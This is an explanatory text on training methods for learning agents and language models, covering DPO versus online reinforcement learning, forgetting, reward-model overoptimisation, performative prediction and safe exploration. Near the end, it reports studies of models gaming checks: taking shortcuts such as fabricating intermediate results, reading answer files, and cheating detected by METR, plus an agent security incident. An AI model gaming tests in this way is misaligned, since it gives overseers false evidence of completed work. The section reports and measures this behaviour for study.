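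The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and records which way it chooses. In a simplified version, the agent can aim for an action to succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times. If it switches from the second aim to the first when k reaches about 30, this implies that the action succeeds about 30% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

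The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. An agent can be optimal for all such goals even if its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully and in which every state can be reached from every other. It shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The choices could contain this information even if nothing inside the agent resembles a simulator.

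A world model of this kind can also leave causal questions open. Suppose the state has two variables, X and Y, that change together at each step. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they usually do not show whether X influences Y or Y influences X within a step. An agent needs to know this to predict what happens when someone else changes X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

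## Fixed datasets and self-generated text in language model fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, first on text people wrote and later on text the model itself generates. These stages use methods from earlier sections, with the prompt x as the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and the response y as the whole sequence of actions.

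| Stage | Takes in | Makes more likely | Who writes the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code | The next token of the text | Mostly people |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good responses | The recorded response | People or another model |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Prompts with a better and a worse response | The better response relative to the worse | Often another model, or an earlier version of this one |
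| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a way to score responses | High-scoring responses | The model in training |

Every stage produces an updated model that gives probabilities for the next token. Pretraining is passive prediction, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on demonstrations, which makes it behaviour cloning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), in its original form, learns from a fixed set of comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning, the current model generates the responses, so the data are on-policy. The score comes from either a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer, or a reward model fitted to comparisons.

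### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y). For each comparison between a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its loss is

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the recorded preference a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

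Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the responses y come from π itself. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is likely to be accurate. The best policy has a simple form:

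π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Suppose the reference model gives a response with reward 0 a probability of 80% and a response with reward 1 a probability of 20%. The probability of the better response rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and above 99.9% with β = 0.1.

Reinforcement learning algorithms can't score every possible response, so they sample some and adjust their probabilities. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the scores. The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong,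 every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling. Solving the formula for the best policy for r gives β · ln(π*/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the constant cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the reward-model loss gives

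−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.02, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.01 and the other to 0.001. The loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. The remaining 0.029 of probability has shifted to responses that are not in the dataset and may be worse than either. An online learner would sample such responses and score them.

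### A puzzle about reward models

The reward model is learned from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and no person has judged the new responses it scores. Yet online training with a reward model usually does better than DPO on the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The question does not arise with a checker, because checking a new answer provides a fact that was not in the data.

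Under ideal conditions, fitting a policy directly to comparisons provably gives the same result as fitting a reward model to them and then using reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward model scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities that some policy gives to its tokens. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy to them. The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy closest to the one that defines the reward model, and finds that same policy. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. The usual argument for interaction is that a learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. It is not clear that this gives reinforcement learning an advantage here, since a language model cannot remove tokens it has already generated.

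The experiments contradict the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 comparisons. They trained one policy with DPO on the comparisons, and a reward model from the same starting point on the same data. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same algorithm, settings and number of updates. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline policy's, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

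### Explanations that did not hold up

Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that the offline method stays less close to the reference policy because the comparisons cover so few responses. They accept that this contributes, but both versions in their experiment used the same penalty, and earlier attempts to add a stronger penalty to DPO had not fully closed the gap.

Another hypothesis is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. In a test of this, the policy wrote summaries for additional posts, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate.

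Another possible explanation for the gap between online training and offline DPO is that a reward model makes better use of varied data than a policy does. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the starting policy wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online training from the starting policy only matched offline DPO on this dataset, but a round of online training still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced. They take that improvement as evidence against the explanation. The match from the starting policy suggests that some of the original gap arose because other models had written the summaries in the fixed dataset. That would be an advantage of on-policy data, unrelated to reward models.

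They also address the idea that on-policy samples are simply more useful. They reply that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from it. This shows that the samples are not strictly necessary, but a real training run cannot do this computation, so the argument leaves open how much the samples help in practice.

The most informative comparison was between a reward model that scored the whole response with a single number and others that added up token probabilities, as DPO does implicitly. With the same data and starting network, the whole-response model predicted held-out preferences more accurately and was better at picking the best of several new summaries.

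### Checking is easier than producing

One proposed explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO is a generation-verification gap, where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In a maze, a short rule can check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy must specify the right turn at every junction, so it takes far more examples to learn. If training finds simple functions first, a reward model can learn the checking rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

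DPO cannot get the same benefit by treating its policy as a reward model. A policy's token probabilities indicate how promising each partial answer is, so they are a value function like Q, which already includes the planning that reinforcement learning would otherwise do. Turning a reward into a policy is hard, and the reverse, though easy, requires having the policy first.

If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases:

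- They shortened the summaries to two words. With so few choices to make, a policy is about as simple as the reward. The online advantage fell to about one point.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human summary. To check a response, the reward model needs to know that summary, and with it, writing a good response is trivial. Online training gave no improvement at all, although a second pass of offline training still gave a small one, so the score had room to rise.

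These are good tests because they could have produced the opposite result. The starting policy wrote the training summaries in the ROUGE-L experiment, which might by itself have reduced the gap. But it also wrote them in the GPT-4o experiment, where online training still improved on offline DPO. The two-word test is weaker because shorter summaries also give the policy less room to drift from its data. The theory also predicts that the gap should disappear with enough comparisons and widen on longer tasks. Swamy and colleagues saw no narrowing as they added data, which they attribute to having too few comparisons, and they did not test longer tasks.

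### How fresh the responses must be

The gap between online and offline training also depends on how carefully researchers set up the offline training. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and got much higher scores than earlier papers had reported, though still below the online version. Hamish Ivison and colleagues reported in 2024 that PPO, an online method, beat DPO by at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains, while better preference data improved some results by up to 8 points. For a team with a limited budget, collecting better preference data could therefore matter more than switching to online training.

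There are also options between the two. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a program to check mathematical answers and a reward model to score replies to ordinary requests. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and the win rate on AlpacaEval, both in per cent:

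| Training | Mathematics | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, all responses from the starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | not tested |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Fully online (DPO and GRPO) | 58.1 to 58.7 | 75.2 to 83.1 |

Offline training achieved a little over half of the online gain in mathematics and about half on ordinary requests. Updating the model that generates responses only occasionally was enough to get the rest. This can make training more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for new weights after every step. The standard errors in mathematics are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the differences among the last three rows mean little there.

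The offline responses in this experiment came from an older version of the same model, so they became outdated as training changed the policy.

### On-policy data without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning differs from cloning in several ways at once: it uses on-policy data, it learns from bad responses as well as good ones, and it often has a KL penalty. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, removed everything but the on-policy data. Their goal was to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. A response scores 1 if it is correct and below a length limit, and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty and the comparison with the group, the update is the average of

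R(y) · ∇ ln π(y | x)

over the model's own responses, where ∇ ln π is the direction that makes y more likely. Responses with R = 0 drop out, and the rest receive the ordinary supervised update. The method therefore amounts to cloning the model's own accepted answers, with new answers as the model changes.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the average response of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters cut its responses by 70% and lost half a point of accuracy. Both results balanced accuracy and length better than those of ten other methods, including more complicated forms of reinforcement learning, and each training step took about half the time and memory. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the on-policy data. The task suited the method because the model could already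 produce short correct answers some of the time and only had to do so more often.

On-policy distillation replaces the score with a teacher, usually a larger model. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student clones them, so the student never sees how to continue after one of its own mistakes. In the method of *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. One version of the loss is

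Σ KL( π_student(· | x, y so far) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y so far) )

summed over the tokens of the student's response. This is DAgger with a language model as the expert. It also provides much more feedback than a checker, which returns a single right or wrong for a response of perhaps a thousand tokens. The developers of Qwen3 reported in 2025 that on-policy distillation brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, using 1,800 hours of GPU time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and used 17,920 hours. That comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. The student also depends on the teacher's advice about text that the teacher would not have written, and such advice may be poor. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where the method hurts as well as where it helps.

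### What a model forgets

Training on a new task can make a model worse at others. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured their accuracy on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from a larger Llama model. The figures are percentage points, and a negative loss means that the model improved on the other tasks:

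| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
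| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then learned less of the new task. The KL penalty does not explain the difference between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, because GRPO did about as well without it, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. GRPO's comparison of each response with others in its group does not explain the difference either. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that comparison, learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little in most cases.

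*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a simulated robot arm. To separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from wrong answers, the paper tested all four combinations on science questions. Both on-policy methods caused little forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers, and both offline methods caused more.

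Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training finds one near the starting policy. In their example, a model sees handwritten digits and must answer even digits with any even number and odd digits with any odd number. Suppose that, for some even digit, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.30, "2" a probability of 0.15, "0" a probability of 0.05, and the odd numbers 0.50 in total. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers changes the probabilities of "4", "2" and "0" to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting distribution. A supervised dataset that labels every even digit "0" is equally correct, but its divergence is 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE converge to the correct policy with the smallest divergence.

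Across training methods in the digit task, the divergence on the new task (measured in the other direction, from the old policy to the new) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it explained 71%. If forgetting depends on this divergence, supervised training on suitably chosen labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the original digit model, and supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

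Chen and colleagues report that the relationship between forgetting and divergence did not always hold in their experiments. One of their results is also hard to reconcile with it. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the starting model caused much more forgetting than GRPO at a similar gain, even though those answers are, in theory, the closest dataset to that model. This may be because several passes over a limited set of answers pull the model towards those particular texts. Forgetting mostly disappeared when Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass, so the data did not have to be perfectly fresh, as in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues.

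### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so it usually misses correct answers that the model very rarely generates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls it an unresolved question whether such training teaches new reasoning or only makes the model better at selecting reasoning it could already produce.

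Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving one problem and a 5% chance of solving another on each attempt. Its pass@1 across the two problems is 27.5%, and its pass@64 is 98%. If training raises its chance on the first problem to 95% but lowers its chance on the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 48% and pass@64 falls to 53%. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that trained models scored higher than the original models at small k but lower at large k.

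*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same in Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall is weak evidence because it may reflect a single problem, as solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give the same figures. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Most of the gain from short training came from formatting the answer properly, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

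The opposing evidence comes from changing the problems the model trains on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used large numbers of samples to find problems at the edge of what the model could solve. A teacher gave guidance on a few of these until some of the model's attempts succeeded, so that reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The new ability came partly from the teacher, so the result does not show that a model can gain it from its own samples alone. Similarly, in tests during Qwen3's development, reinforcement learning left pass@64 on AIME 2024 unchanged at 90.0%, while distillation from a teacher raised it to 93.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

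Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts can solve it in principle, but hardly anyone would find the right answer among the wrong ones. Training that raises the rate to one in two changes what the model can be used for. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which are common when the answer is a small whole number. The evidence fits the view that short training on a model's own outputs mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. The evidence for this view is weaker for long training, where a solution that has become common can be a step towards one the original model would almost never have produced.

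## Wrong rewards, reacting populations and the cost of trials

Training on data from its own actions makes a learner better at earning reward, which helps only if the reward measures what people want. Suppose the addiction clinic rewards a policy for each week in which a patient reports being sober. The clinicians never tried to increase these reports, so a policy that imitates them has no particular tendency to increase them either. A learner that maximises the reward will favour any treatment that produces more reports of sobriety, including one so strict that patients hide their relapses. Further trials would only confirm that this treatment earns a high reward.

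### Why optimising finds the errors in a reward

Suppose each of 1,000 treatment plans has a true value and a measured score, which is the true value plus an error. The values and errors are all independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the plan with the highest score favors plans with large positive errors, as does picking the best of several offline estimates. The top plan scores about 4.6 on average, but half of that is error. Its true value averages about 2.3, compared with 0 for a plan chosen at random, so choosing by score does help.

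The true value can also fall as the learned reward rises. Suppose the quality of an answer with L words is L − L²/600, which rises up to 300 words and then declines. If people compare only answers of 100 to 300 words, a reward model will learn to score longer answers higher. A learner that maximises this score might write 900 words, with a quality of −450. A model trained to imitate the original answers keeps to their lengths, where quality is between 83 and 150. It also copies any faults in those answers, but its training does not push it towards new ones.

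Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

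If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d · (α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

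Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The experiment probably understates the problem because it leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. For example, an annotator may prefer an answer that only looks correct.

### What a limit on departure costs

The KL penalty used in language model training limits how far the policy can move from its reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of response a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 can raise this to at most about 4%, and one within a divergence of 1 to at most about 22%. This limit contains the damage if the reward model wrongly favours these responses, but it also prevents the policy from using them more often if they are excellent.

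In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Training settled closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance from that model was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

How large the limit should be depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain over the reference policy:

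gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even a learner that knew the true reward of each suitable response could only pick the best one. The best of N normally distributed values is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and here N is at most about 2pM.

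With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so raising K above 7.6 cannot raise the ceiling, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. A million comparisons would raise the largest useful K to 9.9 and the ceiling by only 14%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so this result hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic formulas. Under either formula, gains from more data of the same kind come slowly. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their rewards.

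New comparisons on the policy's current responses can help more, because they include responses that the reward model now scores wrongly. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β · d · ln k. The extra rounds do not reduce the ordinary selection of responses that the reward model overrates by chance, or correct a mistake that annotators make every time. Pessimism has a similar limitation, since it lowers estimates where data are thin but does not correct a reward that is consistently wrong in the data.

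### Exploited tests in recent models

When a program checks the answers, a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. The models could do the work honestly or take shortcuts, such as making up intermediate results or reading answers from files that were not part of the task. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model.

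Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a base network. The developers trained V3 further mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). One would expect R1-Zero's rate to be higher if optimising a reward encourages shortcuts more than copying examples does. But all of the later training differed, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the comparison only suggestive.

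Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training includes reinforcement learning among other methods, used no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, they used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs. Neither increase is significant on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Thaman also tested a stricter environment, with less access to files and more checks on each step. This reduced the average rate of shortcut use from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after).

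Results over time are mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark, found exploitation in all three commercial agents it tested, far more often on ambiguous problems. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though the study could not rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of how long a task the model could complete therefore depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. The tests define exploitation differently, so their rates cannot be combined into a single trend.

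### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can be wrong even with a correct objective and accurate data if people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely.

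Let θ be a model and D(θ) the distribution of cases that arises when people use it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ loss(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data from D(θ), so refitting to those data returns the same model.

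Suppose a road has a delay of 40 minutes when nobody publishes a forecast. When someone does, drivers avoid the road, and the delay is

delay = 40 − ½ · forecast

A model fitted to data from before publication forecasts a delay of 40, however many days of data it has. When this forecast is published, the delay falls to 20. Refitting the model to this result gives a forecast of 20, and the delay rises to 30. Further refitting gives forecasts of 30, 25 and 27.5, which approach 26.7, the point where forecast and delay agree. The forecasts alternate between above and below this stable point, and each is half as far from it as the one before.

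If drivers react more strongly, refitting can fail. When each extra minute in the forecast removes one minute of delay, the forecasts alternate between 40 and 0 forever. When it removes 1.5 minutes, the stable forecast is 16, but refitting from a forecast of 20 gives 10, 25, 2.5 and 36.25, with the error growing 1.5 times as large at each refit. Moving the forecast only halfway to the latest delay would work here, because the forecasts then approach 16, going from 20 to 15, 16.25 and 15.94.

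Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε measure how far the distribution of cases moves per unit change in the model. Refitting converges to a single stable point if ε is below a threshold that depends on the shape of the loss. For squared error on a single forecast, the threshold is 1, the same one-for-one limit as in the road example. Above the threshold, refitting can fail to converge. If people react abruptly, there may be no stable point. For instance, if an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half, refitting alternates between 0 and 1.

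### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

On the road, the stable forecast has no error, so it is also optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be adapted to the bank. Suppose that if the bank gave everyone a neutral forecast of 50%, 60% of risky borrowers and 40% of safe borrowers would default. Each percentage point above 50% in the forecast for risky borrowers adds 0.3 points to their default rate, and each point below 50% in the forecast for safe borrowers reduces theirs by 0.3 points.

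| Forecast for risky borrowers | Share that defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal forecast overstates the risk but has the lower average error, because it makes the two groups' outcomes more predictable. It also causes more of the risky borrowers to default, so a bank that wants its customers to repay should not use performative risk alone as its objective.

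When the population reacts weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together, so ordinary refitting gets near the lowest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable and optimal models can otherwise be far apart, and identifies conditions under which an algorithm can minimise the performative risk directly.

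Finding a forecast that stays accurate after publication requires information about how drivers react to it, which records from before publication cannot provide. D(θ), the distribution of delays after forecast θ is published, is the distribution under the intervention do(θ). In the road example, publishing a forecast of 40 gives a delay of 20, and publishing 20 gives a delay of 30. If the delay changes linearly with the forecast, these two results are enough to calculate that a forecast of 26.7 would match the delay it produces. This calculation assumes that the same forecast always produces the same reaction, which would be false if drivers learned to distrust the forecasts.

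People may also react by changing their data. Loan applicants might close credit lines to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case, in which the bank's best model already allows for how applicants will respond.

### What it costs to find out by trying

Learning how people or machines react usually takes real trials, which can be expensive or harmful. There are several ways to limit the harm:

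| Approach | What it buys | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | No new harm while the policy is learning | The records may lack the actions or reactions that matter |
| Simulation | Many cheap trials, including dangerous ones | The policy may rely on the simulator's mistakes |
| Staged release | Real outcomes with few people exposed | Rare failures and large-scale effects may not appear |
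| Constrained exploration | New real data within a limit on harm | Some failures still happen, and good options may remain untried |

Staged release works well for common failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a first stage with 100,000 uses will produce about ten failures, enough to notice before a release with 100 times as many uses. But the first stage has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million uses. A small release can also hide performative effects. If only 1% of drivers see the forecast of 40 minutes and react as before, the delay falls to 39.8 minutes and the forecast looks almost perfect, even though a full release would reduce the delay to 20 minutes.

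Constrained exploration gives each step a cost c as well as a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) states the usual problem:

maximise E[ return ] subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. Because the constraint is on an average, it treats one unit of harm in a tenth of episodes the same as 100 units in one episode in a thousand. It may also apply only to the finished policy. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) observes that most methods for such problems are unsafe while they learn.

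Researchers therefore also measure harm during training, for example as an average over the whole of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adds the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, since 20 unsafe steps in a row may be much worse than 20 isolated ones. Neither measure can always be zero, because a learner that starts with no data and whose only information about danger is a failure signal has to fail a few times to learn what to avoid (*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, 2020).

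Prior knowledge can prevent some of these failures. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a policy known to be safe. It adds up the safety penalties so far, makes a pessimistic estimate of those to come, and switches to the safe policy when continuing might push the total over the allowed limit. It tries riskier behaviour in a learned simulator. The clinic could use its present treatment rules as the safe policy, provided they are safe for the patients in question.

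Caution also limits what a learner can discover. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) restricts the learner to places it can return from, and describes the result as guaranteed safe but potentially suboptimal. In one simulated grid, the strictest setting kept the learner out of the eastern part, where it had the most to learn, while a looser setting let it go there.

Interactive training of language models can now also be risky and expensive. A model cannot affect anything outside the computer while it learns from a fixed collection of text, but during reinforcement learning it may be able to run code and use tools. In August 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)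 reports "great cost and delays" from the stronger security requirements, and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the model use being monitored. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones, then restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It halted training again in September and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, this time without internet access for its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.
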